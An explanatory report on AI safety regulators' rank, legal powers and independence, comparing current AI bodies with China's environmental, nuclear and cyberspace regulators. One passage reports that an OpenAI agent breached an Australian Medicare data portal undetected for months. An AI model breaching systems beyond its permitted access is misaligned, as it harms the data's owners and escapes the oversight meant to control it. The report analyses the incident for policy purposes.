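# Can AI safety regulators constrain large developers and other ministries? Rank, legal powers and independence

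## AI regulators, their rivals and the terms used to compare them

An AI safety regulator is a public body with legal authority to make or enforce binding rules on those who build or use artificial intelligence, to prevent serious harm. Such bodies are new. The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). South Korea's AI act took effect in January 2026, and Poland created a dedicated commission that summer. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australian ministers proposed a regulator on 10 November 2026 for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Regulators of pollution, nuclear power, finance, aviation and personal data have done comparable work for much longer, so their record is the best available guide to how the AI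 regulators may fare.

Governments tell all of these bodies to keep AI safe, but a rich company or a ministry with more influence in the cabinet can disagree with their decisions. Whether a body prevails may depend on its rank in government, its legal powers, and its independence from those who disagree with it. A body can have any one of these without the others, so it helps to have a separate term for each.

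### Terms

*Administrative rank* is a body's formal level in the government hierarchy, which affects whom it can instruct and who must answer it. The US Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Donald Trump announced in October 2026, ranks about as high as a body can. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. Rank applies only within government, so a company need not obey a senior official unless a law requires it.

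A *mandate* is the list of matters a government assigns to a body. Under Poland's act on AI systems (*Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), the new commission's tasks include policing compliance with the EU AI Act (the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI) and supporting the competitiveness of the economy. A mandate does not bind anyone outside that body. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about policy documents: voluntary guidance may explain a practice in more detail than a statute does, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

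A *power to compel* is a legal power, backed by a penalty, to demand information, inspect, order a change, stop a product or impose a fine. A mandate does not include this power. In South Korea, the authorities can order a company to correct a breach and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,300) if it ignores the order, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

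*Formal independence* is statutory protection from instruction, dismissal and budget pressure. The Polish act makes the chair, deputies and members of the commission independent in carrying out their duties, and the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the chair with the Senate's consent. A body's independence also depends heavily on its *host ministry*, the ministry or department that houses it and controls its staff, budget or head. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compared placing AI enforcement in the EU within a department of the European Commission and giving it to an agency at arm's length from the Commission. The Commission would have less control over the agency and less say in its daily management. They preferred a mixture of both.

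*Actual independence* is how far a regulator in practice decides without direction from politicians or the companies it oversees. The two kinds of independence can differ. In Poland, Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, reported in September that the only candidate so far for chair of the AI commission was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy department director in the digital ministry. By the end of that month, Rzeczpospolita had interviewed her as chair in *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026). A government seeking someone who knows both AI and administration would naturally look in that ministry, so her career there does not show that she takes instructions from it. A decision that the ministry dislikes would be better evidence of the commission's independence, but the commission has hardly had time to make one. Some of the rules on inspection and enforcement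 came into force only on 28 October 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Polska powołuje "policję od AI". Nadchodzą kontrole i gigantyczne kary* (2026).

*Capture* is a lasting bias in a regulator's decisions towards the interests of those it regulates. For example, an inspectorate's staff may hope to work for AI companies later and, year after year, close their investigations of those companies without issuing an order. A regulator is not captured just because it loses one case or obeys a minister, though obeying a minister who favours the industry may lead to much the same decisions.

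### Four kinds of body

The names governments give their AI bodies reveal little about their powers, so it is better to compare the bodies by function. An "office" may be able to fine a company while a "force" has no announced means of doing so.

A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. The Polish commission, for example, can carry out inspections, open proceedings and impose administrative fines, according to Spider's Web. While the Polish act was still a bill, Rzeczpospolita's *Rząd wreszcie przyjął projekt ustawy wdrażającej AI Act* described a further power to order a dangerous system out of use at once, without waiting years for a court. The United Kingdom relies on existing regulators, each with its own sector, rather than a new body. According to Novelli and colleagues, a new agency can recruit people for the purpose but may know little about banking or medicine, whereas an existing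 one knows its industry but may clash with other regulators over who is in charge. Poland has tried to combine the advantages of both by drawing four of the commission's seven members from the existing authorities for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecommunications. The act gives those four no pay for the work.

A testing institute examines AI models and publishes or shares what it finds. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute as a government-backed research body that carries out technical evaluations, does basic research and exchanges information. None of these functions obliges a developer to change a model. A good test can still matter a great deal if a regulator acts on it or if the developer prefers fixing a fault to having it made public. Under the Australian plan, the proposed regulator would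 handle enforcement and the country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* places the institute inside the industry department.

A coordinating ministry drafts laws, writes the national plan and gets other ministries to follow it. In Poland the digital ministry does this, and the commission can only propose legislation to the digital minister. Ministers must send the commission their draft AI laws and policies for an opinion, but it cannot veto them. A coordinating ministry is most easily confused with a regulator when it also holds a regulator's powers, as South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT does.

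A task force is a group of officials, sometimes with outsiders, that a government brings together to study a problem or coordinate a response to it, often by a deadline. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to deliver a report to the president, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its members may hold considerable powers in their own departments, but joining the task force does not give them new ones.

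### Two kinds of rival

Developers oppose a regulator with money, with knowledge and with the option to leave.

Some penalties are trivial for large developers. South Korea requires foreign AI companies above a certain size to appoint a local representative. One threshold is global revenue of 1 trillion won a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of that revenue. A fine that grows with turnover, such as the EU's, avoids this problem. Money also helps developers delay regulation. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can classify a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products) as posing systemic risk, which brings heavier safety duties, and the provider can contest the decision. Novelli and colleagues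 regard this right as a proper check on the Commission, but also as a way for providers "with deep pockets" to put off the stricter rules. They expect some of these disputes to reach the EU's Court of Justice.

Delay can help a company even where nobody goes to court. In Poland a company may pay 150 złoty to ask the commission for a binding opinion on how the law applies to its case. If the commission does not reply within 30 days, or 60 in a complicated case, the company's own reading of the law becomes the opinion. The commission may correct it later, but the company must not suffer for having relied on it. An applicant must wait 30 days between requests, so no single company can flood the commission. Still, if the commission has too few staff to reply in time, the applicant can legally rely on its own reading.

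Developers' advantage in knowledge is harder to remove. In June 2026 an agent built by OpenAI (an AI system that acts through software tools rather than only producing text) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports that the Australian government did not learn that its own portal had been breached until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor, but officials could not order any response for three months because they did not know about the breach. The proposed law would address this by requiring developers to report such incidents rapidly and, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, to let independent evaluators test their models.

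Companies can also invest elsewhere, which is milder and more common than leaving. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic, another frontier developer, has warned the Australian government that its planned investments depend on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations. The account is second-hand, and asking for clarity doesn't necessarily mean asking for weak rules. But the warning reaches the ministers who want data centres built. Such pressure should be less effective in larger markets, because a company that withdraws also gives up its customers there.

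The regulator's other rivals are ministries of industry, finance, defence or technology, which have rank, a budget, and usually a mandate to make the industry grow. They may oppose a regulator in good faith. If parliament has told a minister to build up a national AI sector, a regulator who holds back a product makes that job harder, and the minister can object in cabinet, where the regulator may have no seat.

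South Korea's science ministry both promotes and regulates AI. The ministry describes the AI act as designed primarily to foster growth, The Korea Herald reports, and the minister must present a policy blueprint every three years. The ministry also confirms whether a system counts as "high-impact" and so falls under the heavier duties (Mok, 2026, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*). It planned no investigations or sanctions for at least the first year. In January 2026 the government also believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the threshold for the act's safety duties on the most powerful systems. All of this may be sensible caution with a new law, but a ministry that wants the industry to grow could be expected to do the same, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

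Poland only partly separated its regulator, a commission, from the ministry. At the bill stage, according to TVP Info, the digital minister's office was to provide the commission's administrative support, and the fees for individual opinions go to the same office. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska tworzy urząd do nadzoru nad AI*, Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital minister, told a parliamentary subcommittee that regulation holds back AI development in the EU too much. On this account, the act's priority is innovation. Its main tool is the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies try out a technology before selling it.

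The law often puts the work of defence and intelligence ministries outside the regulator's authority. The Polish act does not apply to national defence or to the work of the special services, and it leaves the services' use of AI to the prime minister or a coordinating minister.

An AI safety regulator uses its legal powers mainly against developers and its rank mainly against other ministries, so it may be able to constrain one but not the other. Developers and ministries can also combine against the regulator, as when a developer offers an investment that an industry minister wants.

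### Current AI bodies

The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Body | Where it sits | Can it issue binding orders? | Can it fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Inside the European Commission | Yes, on the Commission's authority | Yes: up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, per OECD |
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | No | No |
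| US Super Intelligence Force | Reports to the president and his chief of staff | No such power announced | No such power announced |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Both a Communist Party office and a state agency | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT | A ministry in its own right | Yes | Yes: up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |
| Poland's Commission for the Development and Security of AI | A separate commission; parliament elects its chair | Yes | Yes |
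| Australia's proposed regulator | Not yet settled | Proposed; no draft law yet | Proposed; amounts not yet settled |

### Questions for every case

A table of this kind records what the law allows, but not whether a body has ever used its powers against a powerful company or ministry. The same four questions therefore apply to each AI body and each older regulator. Can it find out what a company or ministry is doing without relying on what they choose to disclose? Can it order them to stop or change? If they refuse, can it impose a penalty large enough to matter to them? Can anyone overrule the body, or dismiss its head, for using these powers?

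## Rank inside a bureaucracy: China's environmental and nuclear regulators

China raised the status of its environmental regulator in 1998 and again in 2008, then enlarged it in 2018. The regulator's main task, controlling pollution, stayed the same, so its history is useful for studying how rank affects enforcement.

### The equal-rank rule

Every public body in China has a level in one national hierarchy. A provincial governor has the same rank as a minister, according to *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992). Large state companies have a place in the hierarchy too, and the government moves officials between them and the ministries. In 2003, the government made a vice-minister at the telecommunications regulator swap jobs with the president of China Netcom, a state telephone company, according to *The Business of Governing Business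 in China* (Pearson, 2005).

A Chinese government body can give orders to those below it in its own chain of command, but it cannot bind a body of equal rank. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so when they disagree they have to bargain or take the dispute to a shared superior. Lieberthal and Lampton call this system "fragmented authoritarianism". Below the very top, a project often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which has authority over the others. Disputes they cannot settle go up a level, if necessary to a vice-premier or to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee. These leaders receive more disputes than they can handle, so a body that would win on appeal may still prefer to bargain.

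The Danjiangkou Dam, on a tributary of the Yangtze, took years of such bargaining. The original plan was for a dam 175 metres high. In 1965 the planners settled on 152 metres, to save money and displace fewer people. Hubei and Henan, which shared the reservoir, wanted more electricity and irrigation water. In 1966 the central government approved 162 metres but kept the water at the level meant for the lower dam until the provinces had resettled the displaced residents. Hubei stood to gain most of the power and flood protection, and it agreed to take in 80,000 of Henan's displaced residents. Although Henan was poorer and weaker, it could ask for large concessions in return for its consent, because every year of delay left Hubei's factories short of power and its land open to floods.

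A regulator with the same rank as a ministry is in much the same position as Henan. It cannot give the ministry orders, but it can extract concessions if a project needs its approval. Without that power, equal rank gives it little more than a chance to be heard.

Even an official who outranks ministries may have to bargain with them. In the early 1980s Bo Yibo, one of China's most senior economic officials, tried to merge Shanghai's main shipyards into one corporation. Two ministries owned yards and did not want to give them up. Bo traveled to Shanghai several times to negotiate, and the ministries agreed only when a vice-minister from one was promised the job of running the corporation and a vice-minister from the other was promised the chair of its board.

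These examples come from economic ministries, whose officials foreign scholars could interview in the 1980s. Lieberthal warned that almost nobody had comparable access to the security services or to anyone at ministerial rank or above, so the rule may be less accurate for those parts of the state.

Pearson found much the same pattern among newer regulators in Beijing in 2002. The government had classed its securities, insurance, banking and electricity regulators as "service organisations", a category it had mostly used for bodies such as hospitals and research institutes. This classification let them pay more than the civil service and avoid limits on staff numbers, but it also lowered their standing. An official at the insurance regulator told her that in such a body "you are 60% an official", and staff reported that they lacked the clout to deal with ministries. The government responded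 by giving the heads of these regulators ministerial rank.

That did not make them the equals of the planning commission, now called the National Development and Reform Commission, which steers investment across the economy. The commission kept control of electricity prices after the electricity regulator was created. The securities regulator did better, but largely because a 1998 law named it the sole regulator, which helped to end its long fight with the central bank over who should supervise securities firms.

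A statute can therefore partly override the equal-rank rule by entitling a regulator to give orders to a company of any rank. Rank still affects whether the company obeys and, if it does not, who sides with the regulator.

### From agency to enlarged ministry

The National Environmental Protection Agency became a separate body in 1988, when it left the construction ministry. It had vice-ministerial rank, one level below the ministries whose factories and power stations it was supposed to control. According to Conrad's *Bureaucratic Land Rush*, in 1990 the agency joined the foreign ministry, the science commission and the weather service in a group that coordinated climate policy. The weather service, a small technical body, led the group because it had the scientific expertise.

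In 1998 the agency became the State Environmental Protection Administration and rose to ministerial rank, but it was not one of the ministries and commissions that make up the State Council, China's cabinet. It joined them in 2008 as the Ministry of Environmental Protection, which gave it a full part in cabinet decisions. WordDisk's *State Environmental Protection Agency* calls the 1998 administration a ministry-level agency, while Xu and Faure, in *Explaining the Failure of Environmental Law in China*, write that it gained the status of a ministry only in 2008. Both are right, because the first refers to its rank and the second to its membership of the cabinet.

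The environmental regulator's promotion to ministerial rank in 1998 did not give it control of neighbouring policies. According to Conrad, when climate change became important enough for larger bodies to want responsibility for it, the planning commission and the trade commission were the natural front-runners. The environmental regulator was not a serious contender, despite its rank.

The environmental regulator also lacked strong powers. In *China's environmental governance*, written before the 2008 reform, Ma complained that the environmental authorities could only make suggestions and issue fines. Only a local government could order a polluting company to make changes by a deadline. The fines were so small that breaking the law could cost less than obeying it. Ma wanted the regulator to become a ministry so that it could take full part in national decisions, but he also asked for greater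 enforcement powers.

The 2008 reform met the first request but did little about the second. The new ministry had about 300 people in Beijing and perhaps 30 in each of five regional offices, according to He Gang in *New ministry begins to bark, but still lacks bite*. Including affiliated institutes, it had about 2,600 staff, compared with more than 17,000 at the US Environmental Protection Agency. On his population figures, the American agency had about 26 times as many staff per resident. The comparison exaggerates the shortage, because most Chinese inspectors worked for local bureaus and were not in the ministry's total. But the ministry could not direct those inspectors, because local governments paid them and chose their chiefs.

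In 2018 the government replaced the ministry with a larger Ministry of Ecology and Environment. The new ministry had the same rank but a broader mandate, because it took over functions from other ministries, including climate policy from the planning commission. Ma had described how four bodies divided responsibility for water, with one each for pollution, management of the water itself, sewage and groundwater. The 2018 reform moved the control of groundwater pollution into the new ministry. As a result, the ministry needed agreement from fewer bodies of equal rank, which may help a regulator more than a further promotion.

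### Thirty projects and a small fine

In January 2005 the administration ordered a halt to 30 large construction projects, most of them in the power industry. Their builders had started work without an approved environmental impact assessment, a study of the damage a project may do. Together the projects were worth about 118 billion yuan. Three belonged to the state company that was building the Three Gorges Dam. One was the Xiluodu dam, also on the upper Yangtze, with a budget of about 44.6 billion yuan.

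The maximum fine under the impact assessment law was 200,000 yuan, roughly one part in 220,000 of Xiluodu's budget. If the company had borrowed a tenth of the budget at 5 per cent a year, each day of delay would have cost it about 610,000 yuan in interest, three times the maximum fine. A company that considered only the money would have kept building and paid the fine.

The Three Gorges company kept building at first. It was a large state enterprise in a politically connected industry, and Pearson notes that the family of Li Peng, a former premier, had long been connected to electric power. The administration publicised the company's refusal, and within a few weeks work had stopped on all 30 projects. Most of the builders then supplied the missing assessments and resumed. Xiluodu went ahead and is now one of the largest hydroelectric dams in the world.

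The administration got a company of high standing to follow a procedure, which the fine alone could not have achieved. But the order did not show that the administration could refuse such a company permission to build, and it did not deter others for long. In 2006, according to Ma, the administration named more than a dozen other hydroelectric projects that had broken the same law.

The Chinese press called the crackdowns of 2005 to 2007 "environmental storms". Xu and Faure judge that these and the government's other environmental measures had modest effects at best. China had plenty of rules at the time. They report that it had 28 environmental and resource laws and more than 1,300 national environmental standards by about 2011.

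### The "green GDP" accounts

The administration also tried to change how the party judged officials. A local leader whose area grew quickly could expect promotion, even if the growth polluted its rivers. The administration and the National Bureau of Statistics calculated a "green GDP", which subtracts the cost of pollution from economic output. If the party had adopted this measure, a polluting factory would have done less for a mayor's chances of promotion.

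The two bodies published their first report in 2006, which put the losses from pollution in 2004 at 3.05 per cent of GDP. They never published another together, and later estimates came from the environmental side alone. The statistics bureau was responsible for the national accounts, so the administration could not create an official measure of growth without the bureau's cooperation.

He Gang counts the episode among the signs that the regulator was weaker than core ministries such as the planning commission, though he also notes that the accounting was complex. Xu and Faure cite a World Bank estimate that pollution cost China between 2.68 and 5.78 per cent of GDP in 2003, depending mainly on how one values illness and death. A careful statistician could hesitate to grade officials on a number that can double with the choice of method. But the government could have published a range, and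 even the lowest estimate was large enough to embarrass a province that had grown by polluting. The technical doubts gave opponents of the measure a respectable reason to stop it.

### Inspection teams and provincial control

Two later reforms addressed the limits of the ministry's authority without raising its rank again. From 2016, the central leadership sent inspection teams to every province. Each team, led by an official of ministerial rank, spent about a month taking public complaints and questioning provincial leaders, and it could refer officials for discipline. The leading group running the inspections operates under the Politburo, according to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025). A governor can treat the environment minister as an equal but can't treat the Politburo that way, and the Politburo also has a say in the governor's next job.

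The ministry reported that the first round led to penalties for about 29,000 companies and disciplinary action against some 18,000 officials. The fines came to about 1.43 billion yuan, or less than 50,000 yuan per company. Fines that small would hardly matter to a large steelworks. The threat to officials' careers is more likely to have changed behaviour, because it applied to the people who had been protecting such plants.

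The other reform changed who controls the local bureaus. Until then, a city's environmental bureau answered to both the environmental department above it and the city government, and the city government had more power over it. Dialogue Earth reported that local governments could fire bureau chiefs, cut off money for the bureaus' main functions or freeze their staff numbers. An inspector who shut down the city's largest taxpayer therefore risked her job.

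In 2016 the government began moving this control up to the provinces. The provincial environmental department took the lead in running city bureaus, and county bureaus became branches of the city ones. A mayor could no longer easily dismiss an inspector, but a governor still had authority over the department that now ran the inspectors. The reform should therefore work better against a polluter that matters to one city than against one that matters to the whole province.

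*Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* used data on local enforcement to test two ways this reform might reduce pollution. Provincial control might stop local governments from shielding polluters, or it might give the bureaus more money and staff. The study found that the reform reduced pollution, mainly by curbing local protection. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that the extra resources the reform was designed to supply often failed to arrive. The study is therefore good evidence that control over inspectors matters, but much weaker evidence that resources don't, because the bureaus did not reliably receive them.

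Xu, Wang and Luan (2025), in *Selective decentralization under the trend of centralization*, place both reforms in a longer history. They coded 4,948 central policy documents from 1973 to 2023 and found that supervision of environmental enforcement moved from local governments to vertical management, with strong political backing from the centre. Over the same period, the centre gave local governments more freedom to write their own environmental rules, provided they did not contradict national law. These documents record Beijing's orders, which counties do not always carry out. Xiang and Lo (2024), in *Authoritarian environmentalism 2.0*, also see movement in both directions and use the inspection teams as one of their cases.

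### The nuclear safety regulator

Rank is an even more obvious difficulty in nuclear power, where the operators are state companies. A vice-minister heads the National Nuclear Safety Administration, which dates from 1984 and has been part of the environmental regulator since 1998. The head of the China National Nuclear Corporation, which builds and runs reactors and grew out of the former Ministry of Nuclear Industry, also ranks as a vice-minister. So does the head of the National Energy Administration, which plans how many reactors China will build and belongs to the planning commission.

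In January 2011 the State Council's research office recommended moving the nuclear regulator out of the environment ministry and placing it directly under the State Council. Two months later, the Fukushima accident occurred in Japan, where the nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The accident gave the proposal new supporters in China, who argued that a regulator needs enough standing to refuse a company whose head holds the same rank as the regulator's head, and that a regulator inside another ministry has to put its case to the cabinet through that ministry.

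The government did not adopt the proposal. The regulator gained staff, and a nuclear safety law that took effect in 2018 gave it a firmer legal basis, but it stayed in the environment ministry. The strongest safety measure after Fukushima came from above the regulator, when the State Council suspended approvals for new reactors and ordered checks on existing ones.

A company needs the nuclear regulator's licence to build a reactor and again to load fuel, and a reactor without fuel earns nothing. Environmental regulators often lacked this advantage, since a polluting factory can run for years before an inspector arrives. Low rank should therefore do less harm in nuclear licensing than in pollution control, at least while the government above the regulator is willing to accept a refusal. China has had no serious reactor accident, but such accidents are so rare that their absence is weak evidence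 that the arrangement works.

### Does low rank explain weak enforcement?

If low rank was the main cause of weak enforcement, the worst offenders should have been the companies with the highest standing. *Central Protectionism in China* (Eaton and Kostka, 2017) provides some evidence for this. It found that companies owned by the central government had often defied environmental rules over the previous decade. Most of that decade came after the regulator became a ministry. Six firms in electricity and in oil and gas accounted for 62 per cent of the 2,370 reported violations in the study. But these industries are large and dirty, and a firm with hundreds of plants will break more rules than a firm with one. A count of violations per plant would be a better test.

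Promotion should also have made enforcement stricter. Investors seem to have expected this in 2008, since shares in listed polluters fell relative to the market when the government created the ministry. Shares in state-owned companies generally fell less, which is consistent with investors thinking the ministry would have more trouble regulating them. But *The Stock Market's Reaction to Strict Environmental Inspection* cites a 2012 finding that the violations the ministry later published had no significant effect on the share prices of listed companies. Share prices measure investors' expectations rather than pollution, but an offender's shares should have fallen if investors had believed that a violation would lead to a costly order.

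The main rival explanation is that local officials had more to gain from growth than from clean air. Xu and Faure trace this to the party's need to stay in power. They argue that growth wins over the public and keeps elites loyal, so the party sacrifices the environment until pollution itself causes unrest. A minister of any rank would struggle to change those priorities. The provincial reform fits this explanation well, because pollution fell when mayors lost some of their control over inspectors, even though the ministry's rank stayed the same.

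Local growth targets explain less about companies owned by the central government. A mayor may welcome their taxes, but he doesn't appoint their managers and could not easily discipline them. The regulators' low rank probably mattered most for these companies, while local protection probably mattered most for the far more numerous firms that depended on a city or county.

Small fines made both problems worse, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2005 the builders stopped work over a fine that was trivial to them. Since 2015 a revised law has allowed regulators to repeat a fine for each day that a violation continues, so the total now grows with delay. The effect of the staff shortage is harder to judge. Three hundred people in Beijing could not inspect a country that size, but extra inspectors paid by a mayor would have had the same reasons to ignore violations.

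In 2015 the central government toughened enforcement without changing the regulator's rank, which makes for a useful comparison with 2008, when the regulator became a ministry. Listed polluters lost more than $29 billion in market value. Neither size nor political connections protected them, and state-owned firms with excess capacity lost more than most. On this evidence, investors in state companies had more to fear from tougher enforcement than from the regulator's promotion.

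## China's AI regulator among the economic ministries

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data and has written most of the country's binding rules on AI. Unlike China's environmental regulator, which gained standing through promotion, the CAC gained its influence by being both a state agency and an office of the Communist Party.

### One office with two names

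The CAC began in 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, which policed websites and online news. In 2014 the government merged it with the staff of a new party group on cybersecurity, chaired by party leader Xi Jinping. The party turned this group into the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2018, and the CAC is the commission's office. According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the state agency and the party office share an address, a director and a website. A 2018 State Council notice describes them as a single institution with two nameplates, under the party's Central Committee.

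The CAC has the same rank as several ministries, but the commission above it has more authority. In 2018 Xi chaired the commission and the premier was one of two vice-chairs. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs it, and calls this "a quite direct line to real power". The CAC does the commission's staff work, and if a ministry objects to a CAC proposal, the CAC can take the dispute to the commission's chair, who outranks the minister. The rules on cybersecurity reviews give the commission final approval, so a company that resists the CAC may also be resisting the party leadership.

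Despite this access, the early CAC struggled to rein in better-resourced agencies, including the police ministry and the party's own propaganda department, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Other ministries have party connections too. Since 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology has been the office of a party commission on science, much as the CAC is for cyberspace. Outsiders do not know how often the CAC calls on its commission for support. When DigiChina examined the matter in 2022, it found no reports of any meetings.

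### Powers over companies

The CAC can intervene before a product reaches the public. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, issued in December 2021, created a registry for algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Developers must explain how they trained the algorithm and on what data, and must carry out their own security assessment. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the filing. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that some companies had to file more than five times for one app because each algorithm needed its own entry. Later rules on deepfakes and generative AI used the same registry.

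Generative AI services that could influence public opinion must also pass tests before release. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes the technical standards, and CAC teams check how a model answers politically sensitive questions. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that developers filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. It takes the increase as a sign that the CAC has become confident that it can control models' output. The number of companies with a model to register also grew in those years, so the count is weak evidence of how strict the tests are.

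Once a service is running, the CAC can order the company to correct a fault, suspend the service or remove an app from stores. Its heaviest fines come from the data laws rather than the AI rules. The 2021 privacy law, for example, allows fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's previous year's turnover.

### The Didi penalty

The CAC's best-known use of these powers was against Didi, a ride-hailing company. On 2 July 2021, two days after Didi raised $4.4 billion by listing in New York, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company. The CAC barred Didi from registering new users during the review and soon ordered app stores to remove its apps. The review lasted more than a year, although the rules allowed three and a half months at most. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi $1.2 billion, more than a quarter of what it had raised in New York. In yuan, the fine was about 40,000 times the maximum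 the environmental regulator could impose on a dam builder in 2005.

The legal basis for the CAC's review of Didi was doubtful. At the time, Chinese law did not require government approval for a foreign listing, and cybersecurity reviews covered purchases of equipment and services that might endanger security. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC published a draft amendment that would require reviews before foreign listings. It later withheld the full decision on national security grounds. DigiChina suspects that politics mattered more than data security, since Didi may have gone ahead with its listing after the CAC asked it to wait. Outsiders cannot confirm this without the full decision.

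Didi also had no clear way to appeal. DigiChina found no lawsuit against the central CAC. A Harbin court ruled in 2019 that the city's branch was not an administrative body that people could sue, though a Shanghai branch apparently agreed to be a defendant a year later. A Chinese developer probably can't delay a decision by going to court, as one in the EU can. The lack of published reasons also makes it hard for other companies to learn how to comply.

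The case shows that the CAC can hurt a large company, but not that it can do so when the rest of the government objects. In 2021 the party was disciplining the whole technology industry. It had already halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, and another regulator had fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent that year, so the leadership could tolerate the damage. The economic ministries had little reason to defend Didi, and doing so would have risked opposing Xi.

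### The softening of the 2023 generative AI rules

By 2023 the leadership's priorities had changed. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. China's economic growth had dropped to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and the United States had restricted exports of the chips used to train large models. In April 2023 the CAC nevertheless published strict draft rules for generative AI in its own name.

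Carnegie describes an unusual amount of resistance. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while technology companies, particularly the search company Baidu, lobbied quietly. In July the CAC and six other bodies issued a milder text. Zhong Lun's *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations* (2023) lists the six as the planning commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

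| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China, with research and internal use expressly exempt |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
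| Security assessment and registration | All services to the public | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' real identity | Providers must check it | No such clause |
| Profiling of users | Restricted | No such clause |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
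| Penalty where no other law applies | Suspension or closure, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, with no fine |
| Services from abroad that break the rules | No separate clause | The CAC can have other bodies block them |
| Political values | Output must reflect "core socialist values" | The same |

The changes to the rules on accuracy and training data mattered a great deal, because no developer of a large language model could have met the original standard. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* lists the narrower scope among the main changes. Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes the removal of the clauses on profiling and identity. Dropping the identity clause was probably a small concession, since the earlier rules on deepfakes already required users to register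 under their real names.

The final text also commits the state to giving development and security equal importance. The first article of the CAC's draft, as Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translate it in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, already listed the healthy development of generative AI as a purpose, but the draft's other clauses did little to serve it. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call the final text China's first binding regulation on generative AI. It took effect on 15 August 2023.

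The CAC relaxed the clauses that were most expensive for developers and kept the political ones. Bargaining with economic ministries would explain this, but so could company lobbying and advice from scholars. No public record shows which ministry asked for which change.

### The planning commission and the industry ministry

According to Sheehan, China's leaders asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT's release. He says that the government never announced the role and that he does not know how well it works. He has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group of ministries, but he could not confirm it. Carnegie adds that the NDRC has tried to require economic assessments of new regulations. If these became routine, the NDRC could object to a CAC rule before it took effect.

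The best public evidence of the NDRC's new role is that it signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, after not signing the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms or deepfakes. It signed directly after the CAC, and Carnegie treats this second place as a mark of influence because the order of signatures affects budgets and careers. However, the NDRC's place is weaker evidence than its signature, because the co-signatories appear in the same order as in the State Council's standard list of its departments, where the NDRC always precedes the other ministries that signed.

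The first body to sign a document is usually the one in charge, and it varies by subject. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is the first signatory of a 2026 plan for AI in factories, ahead of the CAC and the NDRC, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The industry ministry also led the 2026 rules on ethics reviews of AI research (Sheehan dates them to 2025), although the science ministry had begun the work. Those rules concern how developers carry out research, which the CAC's generative AI rules do not cover.

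The CAC also lost some authority over data. In 2023 the government created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to get more economic use out of data. The CAC had led on data policy but had concentrated on restricting how data was used. It kept its legal powers over data security, privacy and data exports. The first head of the new body had worked at the CAC, and Sheehan suggests his appointment was a political compromise.

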